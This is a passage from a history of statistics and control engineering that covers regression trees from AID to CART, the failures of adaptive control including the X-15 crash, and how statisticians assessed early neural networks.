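A year after Tukey's paper, two survey researchers at the University of Michigan, Morgan and Sonquist (1963), published an automatic method of the kind he had in mind. Analysts of surveys usually assumed that effects add up, so that a degree, for instance, raises earnings by the same amount at every age. Morgan and Sonquist's method did not require this assumption. They called the program Automatic Interaction Detection, or AID, because statisticians say that two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. It was the first published algorithm for what are now called regression trees.

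AID divides people into two groups, then divides each of those groups, and so on. To choose a split, it measures the spread of the outcome $y$ within a group $t$ by the sum of squared distances from the group's mean:

$$S(t) = \sum_{i \in t} (y_i - \bar{y}_t)^2.$$

It then tries every available split and keeps the one with the smallest total $S$ for the two new groups. Suppose four workers aged 25, 35, 45 and 55 earn 10, 12, 20 and 22 dollars an hour. Their mean is 16 and $S$ is 104. If AID separates the youngest worker from the rest, the total falls to 56, and separating the oldest gives the same result. Splitting between 35 and 45 gives each group an $S$ of 2, for a total of 4, so AID chooses that split.

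The program stops dividing a group when the best split would reduce the total by less than a preset fraction of the original $S$. For a new person, it predicts the mean of the group they fall into.

In *History and Future of Binary Segmentation Programs*, Morgan, Solenberger and Nagara ran a later version of the program on the hourly earnings of 5,235 heads of families. The program first separated college graduates, who averaged $19.48, from everyone else, who averaged $10.81. It then divided the graduates by age and the others by whether they were married men, a pattern that a formula with simple additive effects would miss.

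This kind of search is greedy, meaning it takes the best split available at each step and never goes back. It can fail on a problem like exclusive or. If people earn more when exactly one of two conditions holds, neither condition may help predict income on its own, and the program stops before it finds the combination. Morgan and colleagues added an option that looked further ahead for such cases, but they never found any in their data and dropped the option.

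Researchers had long searched survey data for groups like these by hand. Sonquist, Baker and Morgan (1973) said in *Searching for Structure* that AID simulated this search, but reproducibly and with a strategy fixed in advance.

### Why a search finds structure in noise

The best-known attack came from Hillel Einhorn, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, in his 1972 article "Alchemy in the Behavioral Sciences". *The use of classification and regression trees in clinical epidemiology* (Marshall, 2001) quotes his warning that a method which assumes no particular form for the relationship between variables may "make sense out of noise". *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees* (Loh, 2014) reports that Einhorn's simulations showed that AID can overfit severely.

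Suppose, for example, that eight people, four with high earnings and four with low earnings, answer a yes-or-no question that has nothing to do with pay, so that their answers amount to coin tosses. Of the $2^8 = 256$ possible sets of answers, two separate the high earners from the low earners perfectly, so the probability of a perfect split is 1/128, or less than 1%. If one question chosen in advance produced such a split, it would be fair evidence of a real connection.

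Now let a program search 100 such questions and keep the best. The probability that at least one of them gives a perfect split is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{127}{128}\right)^{100} \approx 0.54,$$

and with 500 questions it is 0.98. The winning question looks impressive, but on new people it is as useless as all the others.

A single variable with $m$ categories supplies $2^{m-1} - 1$ questions, one for each way of splitting the categories into two groups. If the eight people live in eight different regions, one of the 127 splits will separate the high earners from the low earners, whatever anyone earns. This also biases a greedy search towards variables with many categories. The danger grows further down the tree, where the groups are smaller. With only four people, a random question gives a perfect split one time in eight.

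Morgan and colleagues replied that their program was not mindless ransacking, since the user had to specify the variables and the procedure in advance, and that the first splits were extremely reliable. They conceded that the last few could easily be accidents unless the user withheld a sample to test them. Yet they drew a lesson from a late split in their own earnings example. Among married male graduates in their thirties, the 155 who had left the state they grew up in earned more than the 174 who had stayed. Morgan and colleagues took this to imply that college graduates "need to move to a different state", but even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that moving raises anyone's pay.

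Peter Doyle, who worked on marketing, added another objection in 1973. If two variables are closely correlated, a split on one may leave nothing for the other to explain. The second variable then never appears in the tree, and a reader may conclude that it doesn't matter. In 1975 the statisticians Yvonne Bishop, Stephen Fienberg and Paul Holland criticised AID for ignoring how samples vary by chance.

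So the earliest critics were not mainly statisticians. Loh writes that AID attracted little interest from statisticians at first, while engineers and computer scientists were developing faster ways to search for splits. Statisticians seem to have neglected AID more than they rejected it, although the objections probably gave them little reason to reconsider it.

One remedy was to take the search into account when judging a split. Gordon Kass did this in 1980 with a program called CHAID, which uses the Bonferroni correction. In its simplest form, the correction multiplies the probability of getting a result by chance by the number of results searched. If a perfect split has a chance probability of 1/128 and is found among 100 questions, its corrected probability is 100/128, or 0.78, which is far too high to count as evidence.

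### Methods with few assumptions

Statisticians were also inventing methods that needed no detailed model of the data. In 1951 Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges of Berkeley described nearest-neighbour classification in a report for the US Air Force. To classify a new case, the method finds the most similar known cases and takes a majority vote among them. Fix and Hodges proved that it is consistent if the number of voters grows with the sample, but more slowly than the sample does. But two electrical engineers, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart, published the best-known theorem about the method in 1967. They showed that, with a very large sample, using a single nearest neighbour gives at most twice the error rate of the best possible rule.

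Cross-validation estimates prediction error without permanently setting data aside. Psychologists had tested regression formulas on fresh samples since the 1930s, and in 1974 the British statistician Mervyn Stone treated the idea generally, as a way both to choose a method and to assess it. With the four points fitted by a straight line earlier, we can leave out each point in turn, fit a line to the other three, and measure how far it misses the omitted point. The misses are about 0.03, −0.19, 0.33 and −0.37. Their typical size is 0.26, compared with 0.14 for the line fitted to all four points.

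Bradley Efron's bootstrap, published in 1979, measures the uncertainty of an estimate by drawing new samples from the data. For example, to find a standard error for the median of 2, 4 and 9, we draw three of these values with replacement, which can happen in 27 equally likely ways. The median of the new sample is 2 in seven of them, 4 in thirteen and 9 in seven. The standard deviation of these medians, about 2.6, is the standard error. Three values are far too few to give a trustworthy answer, but the method works the same way for larger samples and for statistics that have no convenient formula. It needs a great deal of computing but no assumption about the shape of the noise, although the basic version still assumes independent observations.

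Efron published the bootstrap in the *Annals of Statistics*, where Breiman saw only articles that relied on models. Jones also quotes Efron as arguing that year that the computer had "redefined 'simple' in the mathematical sciences". A method with weak assumptions could evidently gain acceptance at the top of the discipline, at least if its inventor could also analyse it mathematically.

### The chlorine project

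Breiman began working on decision trees as a consultant. In the mid-1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was testing thousands of compounds a year for toxicity. It could cheaply measure a compound's mass spectrum, which shows how often the compound breaks into fragments of each weight, but a trained chemist had to work out the structure from the spectrum. Many toxic compounds contain chlorine or related elements, so the agency wanted a program to detect chlorine from the spectrum.

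To predict whether a compound contained chlorine, Breiman randomly divided the spectra of 30,000 compounds of known structure into 25,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. Standard statistical methods for separating two classes require the same number of measurements for every case, but the length of a spectrum varies with the weight of the compound. So he wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions, based on what chemists knew about how chlorine appears in a spectrum, and used a tree algorithm to select among them. The tree was right about 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without.

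Einhorn had warned about searches like this one, through 1,500 questions, but a tree that had only fitted noise would have failed on the 5,000 test compounds. Another of Breiman's projects, which tried to forecast ozone in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables, failed the same kind of check. He fitted regression equations to five years of data and tested them on the next two, and they gave too many false alarms.

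In the late 1970s, Breiman explained the tree method to a friend from the Berkeley statistics department who was visiting him in Los Angeles. The friend, whom Breiman calls prominent but does not name, first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

A noise model would have added little to the EPA's project. The agency wanted to know how often the program would be right, and the test set measured that, as long as future compounds resembled those in the database. The question suggests what a leading statistician thought of first, but it doesn't show that he dismissed the method. Breiman reports nothing else from the conversation.

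### Growing and pruning

Jerome Friedman, a physicist who led a computing group at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, came to trees another way. In *A Conversation with Jerry Friedman* (Fisher, 2015), he recalled looking for a fast way to find nearest neighbours around 1974. His algorithm repeatedly divided the data into boxes, and he realised that if he chose the divisions to separate the classes, he could classify with the boxes and would not need the neighbours. Friedman and Breiman met again at a 1977 conference in Dallas and later worked with the statisticians Richard Olshen and Charles Stone. In 1984 the four published *Classification and Regression Trees*, and both the book and its program are known as CART.

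AID had stopped splitting when the next split looked too small to be worthwhile. A low threshold lets in noise, and a high one can miss a good split that lies beneath a poor one. CART instead grows a tree that is much too large and then cuts it back. For each possible smaller tree $T$, it calculates

$$R_\alpha(T) = R(T) + \alpha\,|T|,$$

where $R(T)$ is the error rate on the training data, $|T|$ is the number of final groups, or leaves, and $\alpha$ is a penalty for each leaf. A branch survives only if it reduces the error by more than its leaves cost.

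Suppose a tree grown on 200 cases has ten leaves and an error of 2%. As $\alpha$ rises, CART removes the weakest branches first, and the tree shrinks to four leaves, then two, then one.

| Leaves | Error on training data | Penalised cost with $\alpha = 0.01$ | Cross-validated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 0.12 | 14% |
| 4 | 5% | 0.09 | 8% |
| 2 | 15% | 0.17 | 17% |
| 1 | 40% | 0.41 | 40% |

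In this invented example, the tree with four leaves has the lowest cost for any $\alpha$ between 0.005 and 0.05. Training error can't be used to choose $\alpha$, because it is always lowest for the largest tree, so CART uses cross-validation. It divides the 200 cases into ten groups of 20, grows and prunes trees on 180 cases at a time, and counts their errors on the 20 left out. The search for splits has to be repeated each time without the omitted cases, or those cases would influence the trees they are meant to test. Here the four-leaf tree has the lowest cross-validation error, and the six extra leaves of the largest tree fitted noise.

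The book also proves that any method of this type is consistent under certain conditions, meaning that its error rate approaches the lowest that any rule could achieve. Roughly, the boxes must shrink as the sample grows while each still collects more and more cases. The theorem doesn't show that a greedy search will produce such boxes, so it offers little assurance about a particular tree, and in practice cross-validation offers more.

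Einhorn's objection to AID was right, and CART met it with pruning and cross-validation, neither of which needs a noise model. CART only partly met Doyle's objection. It looks for substitute splits on other variables, which can reveal a variable hidden behind a correlated one, but Marshall argued in 2001 that groups found by trees were still often hard to interpret or believe. Loh adds that CART kept AID's bias towards variables with many possible splits.

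### How statisticians received CART

Friedman told Fisher that the four wrote a book because no statistics journal of the time would have published such work. He describes no rejected manuscript, so his remark is evidence only of what they expected. They may have been too pessimistic. Morgan and Sonquist's paper had appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, and Kass's in *Applied Statistics*. In 1978 Olshen and Louis Gordon had published theorems about classification by recursive partitioning in the *Annals of Statistics*. But a long account of a program is different from theorems about trees, and Friedman may have been right that journals would have rejected it.

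Universities were more welcoming. Berkeley hired Breiman and Charles Stone in 1980. Olshen repeats a story in *Remembering Leo Breiman* that a colleague there told the dean he was against almost everything but thought these would be great appointments. Stanford made Friedman a half-time professor of statistics in 1981, although he had never taken a statistics course. Breiman's start as a probability theorist probably helped, because nobody could say that he worked on methods because he couldn't do mathematics.

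Friedman recalled that the CART program then "just sat there" while statisticians asked what it was for, and that Ross Quinlan and other machine learning researchers made trees popular. After one of Friedman's talks, Colin Mallows, a colleague of Tukey's at Bell Laboratories, told him that the work was fascinating but wasn't statistics. Friedman thought this was the general feeling. He remembered people being puzzled and asking where the mathematics was, but not being hostile.

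## How failures taught control engineers to demand proofs, 1958 to 1990

A decision tree that has fitted noise makes bad predictions, and a test set will reveal them. Control engineers face a worse problem, because a controller acts on the machine it measures, so its mistakes affect what it measures next. In *Control*, a history of the field, Åström and Kumar (2014) call the resulting risk of instability the major drawback of feedback.

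Engineers used feedback widely before they had much theory about it. By 1868 England had more than 75,000 governors, devices with spinning weights that hold a steam engine at a constant speed. In that year James Clerk Maxwell showed that the roots of an algebraic equation determine whether an engine and its governor will settle down. Edward Routh and Adolf Hurwitz later found ways to check the roots without solving the equation. For the cubic

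$$s^3 + a_1s^2 + a_2s + \mu = 0$$

with positive coefficients, the test is whether $\mu < a_1a_2$. If so, any disturbance dies away. If $\mu$ is larger than $a_1a_2$, the system oscillates more and more widely.

Åström and Kumar describe respect for mathematical rigour as a hallmark of control research, and suggest that the field may have inherited it from electrical circuit theory. So failures can't be the whole reason control engineers wanted proofs, but they help explain which proofs the engineers wanted.

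### The MIT rule

The air that a fast aircraft flies through may be thick or thin, and the same movement of the tail has very different effects in each. A controller with fixed settings may therefore suit only part of a flight. In 1958 Philip Whitaker and his colleagues at MIT published a rule by which a controller could change its own settings in the air. The designer first chooses a reference model, an equation for how the aircraft ought to respond. If $y$ is the actual response, $y_m$ the model's response and $e = y - y_m$ the error, the MIT rule adjusts a setting $\theta$ by

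$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\gamma\, e\,\frac{\partial e}{\partial\theta}.$$

This is the gradient rule that Widrow and Hoff used for Adaline, with $Q = \tfrac12 e^2$ and continuous time in place of separate steps. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, write that its main idea is still part of all adaptive control.

But when an operator turned one of Adaline's knobs, the meter moved at once. An aircraft takes time to respond, and the rule goes on changing $\theta$ in the meantime. To see what can happen, let the plant be

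$$y'' + a_1y' + a_2y = k\theta r,$$

where $r$ is the pilot's command and the designer does not know the constant $k$. The reference model has the same left-hand side, with the desired gain in place of $k\theta$. If $\theta$ stayed still, a small change in it would alter $y$ in proportion to $y_m$, because both are responses to $r$ through the same lag. The MIT rule then becomes, with the constants absorbed into $\gamma$,

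$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\gamma\, y_m\,(y - y_m).$$

Now hold the command constant and wait until $y_m$ is constant too. Differentiating the plant equation and substituting the rule gives

$$e''' + a_1e'' + a_2e' + \mu e = 0, \qquad \mu = \gamma k r y_m.$$

Trying a solution of the form $e^{st}$ leads to the cubic above, so the system is stable only if $\mu < a_1a_2$.

Suppose $a_1 = a_2 = k = 1$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $y_m = r$. Then $\mu = 0.1r^2$. With a command of 3, $\mu$ is 0.9 and each swing of the error is about 16% smaller than the last. With a command of 3.5, $\mu$ is 1.225 and each swing is about 35% larger. An engineer who tried commands of 1, 2 and 3 would have seen the system settle every time and could easily have approved it.

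The command enters $\mu$ twice, once through the plant and once through the rule, so doubling the command makes the adaptation four times as strong. A smaller $\gamma$ raises the limit on the command, but a large enough command will still exceed it. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that engineers soon realised the rule could cause instability, especially when the lag between measuring the error and adjusting the settings was long enough.

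### The loss of an X-15

The best-known disaster in adaptive control involved an X-15, an American rocket plane, whose controller used a different heuristic. The X-15 could climb above 350,000 feet, where the air is too thin for tail surfaces to work and small rockets have to turn the aircraft instead. One of the three X-15s had an adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller raised the gain, or strength, of its feedback until the system began to oscillate on the verge of instability. If the oscillation grew beyond a preset size, the controller reduced the gain.

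This meant the designers did not have to know the aircraft's aerodynamics accurately in advance, which NASA listed among the controller's advantages. The Air Force had paid for theoretical studies and then for test flights in two other kinds of aircraft before fitting the controller to the X-15. The controller flew 65 times between 1961 and 1967, with only two persistent failures, each affecting a single axis.

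*Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, by Thompson and Welsh, describes how the gain could end up too low or too high. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements all produced some signal at the frequency the controller monitored, which could make it reduce the gain needlessly. Very large signals could overload the electronics and hide a real oscillation, so the gain rose too far.

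Both happened on 15 November 1967. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight second by second. A minute after release, the motor of a scientific experiment on the right wing tip began to spark, and the electrical noise drove the gain down. Nobody had tested the experiment under flight conditions, because the rules did not require such tests for equipment the aircraft could fly without. The small rockets switched on automatically only when the gain was high, so they stayed off most of the time above the atmosphere. No light in the cockpit warned the pilot, Major Michael Adams.

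Adams eventually took manual control of the rockets. His main attitude instrument had two modes, and his actions suggest that he mistook one for the other. The aircraft turned sideways to its path and went into a spin, then came out of it at about 120,000 feet. Large signals during the spin had driven the controller's gain to its maximum. The controller should have reduced the gain as the air thickened, but the tail surfaces were already swinging back and forth as fast as they could move. Seventeen seconds after this oscillation began, the aircraft started to break up, and Adams was killed.

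Thompson and Welsh concluded that the loss could not be blamed solely on the adaptive concept, but that the concept "cannot be absolved" because in theory it was supposed to work despite such practical complications. Barshi and colleagues hold that the sparking started the accident and that the controller's oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They also think that ground controllers could very likely have saved the flight by ending the mission when they saw signs of malfunction, and that Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by switching off the MH-96. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise traces the loss of control to a combination of electrical, flight control and instrument failures.

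In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight with the MH-96 and with a modern adaptive controller that had a stability proof, which they called "provably correct". The simulated aircraft recovered with the modern controller. However, they represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface, whereas the other accounts describe low gain and rockets that stayed off. The simulation is good evidence that the newer design can survive one severe fault, but it doesn't support their further claim that every one of the programme's 200 or so flights would have been safe.

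The accident is also weaker evidence for the importance of proofs than it first appears. Theorists were publishing stable alternatives to the MIT rule by 1966, the year before Adams died. Thompson and Welsh drew a lesson about simplicity, advising designers to make sure that an adaptive system had distinct advantages before accepting its complexity. Pilots had rated the X-15s with fixed gains about as highly as the adaptive one, except in thin air. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) found no other aerospace accident that had killed a crew member in a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

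The record before the crash shows that a run of successes guarantees little. If each flight had carried the same independent risk of a loss, 64 safe flights would have been compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk as high as 4.6% per flight. That is very high for an aircraft with a person in it, and engineers could not have flown thousands of X-15 missions to establish a much lower limit.

### Lyapunov's method

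The alternative to the MIT rule came from Aleksandr Lyapunov, a Russian mathematician who had published a general theory of stability in 1892. His method is to find a quantity, like the energy of a swinging pendulum, that can never increase. If the errors can't grow without increasing that quantity, they can't grow. In the 1960s, Patrick Parks and several others chose the quantity first and then looked for an adaptation rule that would keep it from increasing.

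The plant from the earlier example shows how this works. Let $a_1 = a_2 = k = 1$ and let the reference model be $y_m'' + y_m' + y_m = r$, so that the correct setting is $\theta = 1$. Subtracting the two equations gives

$$e'' + e' + e = (\theta - 1)\,r.$$

Replace the MIT rule with

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\gamma\, r\,(e + e')$$

and consider the quantity

$$V = e^2 + (e + e')^2 + \frac{(\theta-1)^2}{\gamma}.$$

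The first two terms of $V$ change at the rate $-2e^2 + 2(e+e')(\theta-1)r$, and the third at the rate $-2(\theta-1)\,r\,(e+e')$. The parts that contain $\theta - 1$ cancel, which is the reason for choosing this rule, and what remains is

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -2e^2.$$

So $V$ never increases, and the error and the setting stay within limits set by their starting values. This holds for any command, constant or changing, and for any positive $\gamma$. With the constant command of 3.5, for which the MIT rule failed, the cubic becomes $s^3 + s^2 + 2.225s + 1.225 = 0$, which easily passes the test.

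The new rule uses the command in place of the model's delayed response, and it depends on the error's rate of change, $e'$, as well as its size. But $e'$ is hard to measure when the readings are noisy. It took theorists until about 1980 to extend the method to higher-order plants without measuring such rates of change. Several groups, in the United States and elsewhere, eventually proved that their adaptive controllers were stable for a broad class of plants.

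Control journals published adaptive methods before these proofs existed. In 1973 *Automatica* printed a paper by Karl Johan Åström and Björn Wittenmark on the self-tuning regulator, a controller that repeatedly re-estimates the equation describing its plant. They showed that if the estimates settle, the regulator can become the one a designer who knew the plant would have chosen to keep the output as steady as possible. They did not prove in general that the estimates would settle, and theorists worked on that question for years afterwards. By then, Tsypkin had already linked adaptation to the convergence theorems of statistics.

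### A counterexample to the stability proofs

The proofs soon turned out to guarantee less than engineers might have hoped. In 1982 Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein, all at MIT, presented simulations in which controllers that had been proved stable became unstable. Valavani had co-written one of those proofs. Other researchers found errors in the simulations. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) thanked them in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* and published corrected simulations there, in which the controllers still became unstable.

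In their main example the designer believes that the plant obeys $y' + y = 2u$, where $u$ is the control signal. Engineers write this as the transfer function $2/(s+1)$. The true plant is

$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}.$$

The second factor represents the unmodelled dynamics. For slow signals it is close to 1 and only delays the response by about an eighth of a second, so a designer could easily miss it.

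Let $\kappa$ be the strength of the feedback from the output. According to the designer's equation, the loop is stable for every positive $\kappa$. With the true plant, the roots that matter are those of

$$s^3 + 31s^2 + 259s + 229 + 458\kappa = 0,$$

and the Routh–Hurwitz test requires $229 + 458\kappa < 31 \times 259 = 8{,}029$, or $\kappa < 17$. The simulations started at 0.65, which is well within the limit.

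The controller adjusts $\kappa$ itself, at a rate equal to the error multiplied by the measured output. Rohrs and his co-authors held the command at 2 and added a small disturbance, $0.5\sin 8t$, to the output. The disturbance appears in both the error and the measured output, so their product includes the disturbance squared, which is never negative and averages $\tfrac12 \times 0.5^2 = 0.125$. If we ignore the loop's own effect on the oscillation, $\kappa$ rises by about 0.125 a second and reaches 17 after about two minutes. For most of that time the output seems to have settled into a small, steady oscillation, but then the system becomes unstable.

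A disturbance of $0.5\sin 16.1t$ causes instability in another way. At that frequency the true plant delays the signal by half a cycle, so the controller's corrections reinforce the oscillation they should cancel. A smaller disturbance only postpones the instability. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving the disturbance quadruples that time.

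None of this contradicted the theorems, which assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, roughly the number of stages of lag between the control signal and the output. In the example, the designer believes this number is 1 when it is really 3. The stability analysis also left out disturbances. Rohrs and his colleagues argued that every physical system has unmodelled dynamics at high enough frequencies, and that nobody can isolate a plant from every disturbance, such as the hum of the mains. They concluded that the existing algorithms were not "serious practical alternatives" to other methods of control.

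Their proof covered only part of their case. It showed that a component of the adaptation mechanism has infinite gain, meaning that its output can exceed any fixed multiple of its input. They called their explanation of how this causes instability "somewhat heuristic" and relied on simulations to confirm it. In this dispute, experiments counted as evidence against theorems, or at least against the usefulness of their assumptions.

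Other control theorists set out to repair the method. One remedy, by Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotovic, adds a leak that constantly pulls the setting back towards zero:

$$\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = e\,y - 0.05\,\kappa.$$

With an average push of 0.125, $\kappa$ now settles near 0.125/0.05 = 2.5, well below 17. However, the leak pulls $\kappa$ away from its best value even when there is no disturbance. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such changes to regularisation in machine learning, which penalises large weights to limit overfitting.

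Another remedy stops the adaptation whenever the error is small enough to come from disturbances alone, which requires the designer to know how large the disturbances can be. A third keeps the original rule but varies the commands enough to reveal the correct settings. The drawback of the third remedy is a conflict that the Soviet theorist Alexander Feldbaum had pointed out in 1960. A controller with little information about its plant has to probe the plant to learn how it behaves, but also has to act cautiously to keep it stable.

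By the late 1980s theorists had proofs that allowed for bounded disturbances and some unmodelled dynamics, work known as robust adaptive control. Anderson, in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory*, describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, and argues that people need explanations and remedies for such failures if they are to trust the technology. After one set of proofs turned out to be inadequate, theorists looked for theorems with more realistic assumptions. About thirty years passed between the MIT rule and a reasonably complete account of how to make its successors safe.

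### Optimal control without a safety margin

A detailed noise model did not make controllers safe either. The main example is linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, a central method of the 1960s and 1970s. The designer writes linear equations for the plant, assumes Gaussian disturbances and measurement errors, and chooses a quadratic cost for errors and control effort. A Kalman filter estimates the plant's state from the noisy measurements, and the controller acts on that estimate. If the assumptions hold, the system is stable and has the lowest possible average cost.

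Engineers also want a stability margin, an allowance for differences between the plant and its equations. Theorists knew that if the controller could measure every variable exactly, the optimal design would remain stable even if the plant responded to the control signal much more strongly than expected, or only a little over half as strongly. "Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators," a short paper John Doyle published in 1978 with the abstract "There are none," showed that LQG controllers, which estimate those variables from noisy measurements, have no guaranteed margins.

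Doyle's counterexample was an unstable plant with two variables. Let $q$ be the weight that the designer gives to errors in the cost and $\sigma$ the assumed strength of the disturbances, and define

$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

If the real plant responds to the control signal $m$ times as strongly as its equations predict, the system is unstable whenever

$$m > 1 + \frac{1}{fd}.$$

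For $q = \sigma = 60$, both $f$ and $d$ are 10, so the system becomes unstable if the plant responds just over 1% too strongly. For $q = \sigma = 9{,}996$, the margin is about 0.01%. A designer can make the margin arbitrarily small by increasing $q$ and $\sigma$, and the controller is still optimal according to the theorem.

The noise model in LQG control represents everything the designer doesn't know as random pushes of a fixed strength. But the effect of an error in the plant's gain grows with the control signal and then feeds back into it. So LQG control had both a proof and the assumption that statisticians were said to insist on, but neither protected the engineer from a small mistake in the equations.

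In the 1980s control theorists developed robust control, which aims to guarantee stability for a whole set of possible plants. *Overview of the Field*, a chapter of a panel report on control, counts it as the third generation of control theory and says it brought back the early engineers' concern with uncertainty. Soviet researchers had been working on the same problem. Fradkov and Polyak describe a theorem that Vladimir Kharitonov published in 1978, the same year as Doyle's paper. When a designer knows only a range for each coefficient of the equation that determines stability, checking four of the infinitely many possible equations is enough to establish stability for all of them. The theorem raised hopes that were largely disappointed, because it did not extend to many of the problems engineers cared about.

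### The dispute over fuzzy control

Meanwhile, engineers were using another kind of controller, the fuzzy controller, with little stability theory to support it. Lotfi Zadeh of Berkeley, already known for his work on the mathematical theory of systems, introduced fuzzy sets in 1965. An object can belong to a fuzzy set to a degree between 0 and 1, so a boiler's pressure might be "slightly low" to degree 0.7 and "very low" to degree 0.3. If an operator's rules are to add 10 units of heat when the pressure is slightly low and 30 when it is very low, a simple fuzzy controller weights each amount by its degree and adds $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 30 = 16$ units.

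At a conference in Bordeaux in 1972, Kalman attacked fuzzification in front of Zadeh. He called it "a kind of scientific permissiveness" and complained that it offered slogans in place of hard scientific work. Zadeh answered that he had once shared Kalman's faith in precise mathematics but no longer believed it could solve the kinds of problems he was talking about. Kalman was objecting to vagueness itself, since nobody had yet built a fuzzy controller that he could have faulted for lacking a stability proof.

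Ebrahim Mamdani and his student Seto Assilian ran the first fuzzy control experiments at Queen Mary College in London, using verbal rules to control a small steam engine. They reported in 1975 that the results compared well with those of a conventional controller. By the early 1980s a Danish company, F. L. Smidth, was using fuzzy control on cement kilns. Kilns suited the method because skilled operators already ran them by rules of thumb and nobody had good equations for them. In 1987 Hitachi's fuzzy controller began driving trains on the new subway in Sendai, Japan. Kazuo Tanaka and Michio Sugeno published the best-known general stability conditions for fuzzy systems in 1992, having derived them with Lyapunov's method.

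Mamdani later defended this order, arguing that testing a prototype matters more than analysing its stability, and that stability analysis can never be a sufficient test on its own. Rohrs's counterexample supports the second point, since the controllers in it had passed the analysis. The X-15 shows the risk in the first. Mamdani's position is much more convincing for a plant like a cement kiln, which changes slowly and has an operator standing by who can take over, than for an aircraft that can break up seventeen seconds after an oscillation begins.

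Control theorists remained divided over fuzzy control. Athans, one of Rohrs's co-authors, was still arguing against it in a public debate with Zadeh in 1999. By then it had its own conferences and a journal, *Fuzzy Sets and Systems*, founded in 1978. But it never fully separated from control theory, and *Overview of the Field* lists it, along with neural and adaptive control, among the discipline's newer branches.

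## Statisticians examine neural networks, 1986 to 1996

David Rumelhart and his colleagues popularised backpropagation in 1986, and engineers, physicists and psychologists quickly took it up. Statisticians started publishing long assessments of it a few years later, and most of them began by pointing out that it resembled something they had seen before.

### A network as a regression

The usual network had one hidden layer, a row of $h$ units between the inputs and the output. Its prediction from inputs $x_1, \dots, x_p$ is

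$$f(x;w) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{h} v_j\,\varphi\Big(a_j + \sum_{i=1}^{p} w_{ij}x_i\Big), \qquad \varphi(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Each hidden unit adds up the weighted inputs and squashes the sum to a number between 0 and 1, and the output is a weighted sum of those numbers. Logistic regression uses the same function, so the Oxford statistician Brian Ripley suggested that his colleagues think of a network as a "regression of logistic regressions" (Ripley, 1997, *Can Statistical Theory Help Us Use Neural Networks Better?*). A network with ten inputs and five hidden units has 61 adjustable numbers, compared with 11 for a linear regression on the same inputs.

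Training usually meant using gradient descent to make the sum of squared errors small. A statistician can arrive at the same sum from a noise model. Suppose that each $y_n$ equals $f(x_n;w)$ plus an independent, normally distributed error with variance $\sigma^2$. Minus the logarithm of the probability density of all $N$ observations is then

$$\frac{N}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(y_n - f(x_n;w)\big)^2.$$

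Only the last sum depends on the weights, so the weights with the smallest squared error also make the data most probable. Statisticians call these weights the maximum likelihood estimate. A programmer who minimized squared error was therefore looking for the same weights as a statistician who assumed normal errors, even if the programmer never mentioned noise.

But the programmer didn't need that assumption. In *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992), Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat point out that the average value of $y$ for a given $x$ is always the prediction with the smallest expected squared error. If $y$ is 1 for a loan that defaults and 0 for one that doesn't, this average is the probability of default.

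Halbert White, an econometrician in San Diego, worked out much of the early theory. In *Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (1989), he treated backpropagation as a case of Robbins and Monro's 1951 procedure and applied its convergence theorems. A year later he showed that a network can be consistent if its size grows at a suitable rate with the amount of data. Geman and colleagues note that this result relies on some optimistic assumptions about finding the best weights. Still, by 1990 networks had a consistency theorem like CART's, with the same weakness.

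### New names and publicity

Warren Sarle of the software company SAS Institute treated neural networks as regression models and complained in *Neural Networks and Statistical Models* (1994) that their users had renamed a good deal of statistics. He translated the jargon and argued that standard statistical software could fit the usual networks. The statistician Robert Tibshirani compiled a joke glossary, which O'Connor (2008) reproduces in *Statistics vs. Machine Learning, fight!*. It lists "weights" as parameters, "learning" as fitting, and a large grant as $1,000,000 in machine learning and $50,000 in statistics.

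Cheng and Titterington (1994) set out the links between neural networks and statistics at length in *Neural Networks*, a review that *Statistical Science* published with a discussion. In their contribution to the discussion, *Comment*, Bienenstock and Geman (1994) described one popular type of network as "a kernel method for regression with a picture". They also contrasted the name "Boltzmann machine" with a statistician's name for much the same thing, "semiparametric estimation via maximum likelihood".

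The complaint was mostly right, but the network researchers had contributed more than vocabulary. The most similar statistical method, Friedman and Werner Stuetzle's projection pursuit regression of 1981, was harder to fit well, according to Dybowski in *Neural Computation in Medicine*. Statisticians had also publicized their own methods poorly. Ripley (1994), in *Neural Networks and Related Methods for Classification*, observed that networks were widely used while the nonlinear methods developed in statistics were much less known. If networks really were nonlinear regression, statisticians had a reason to adopt them.

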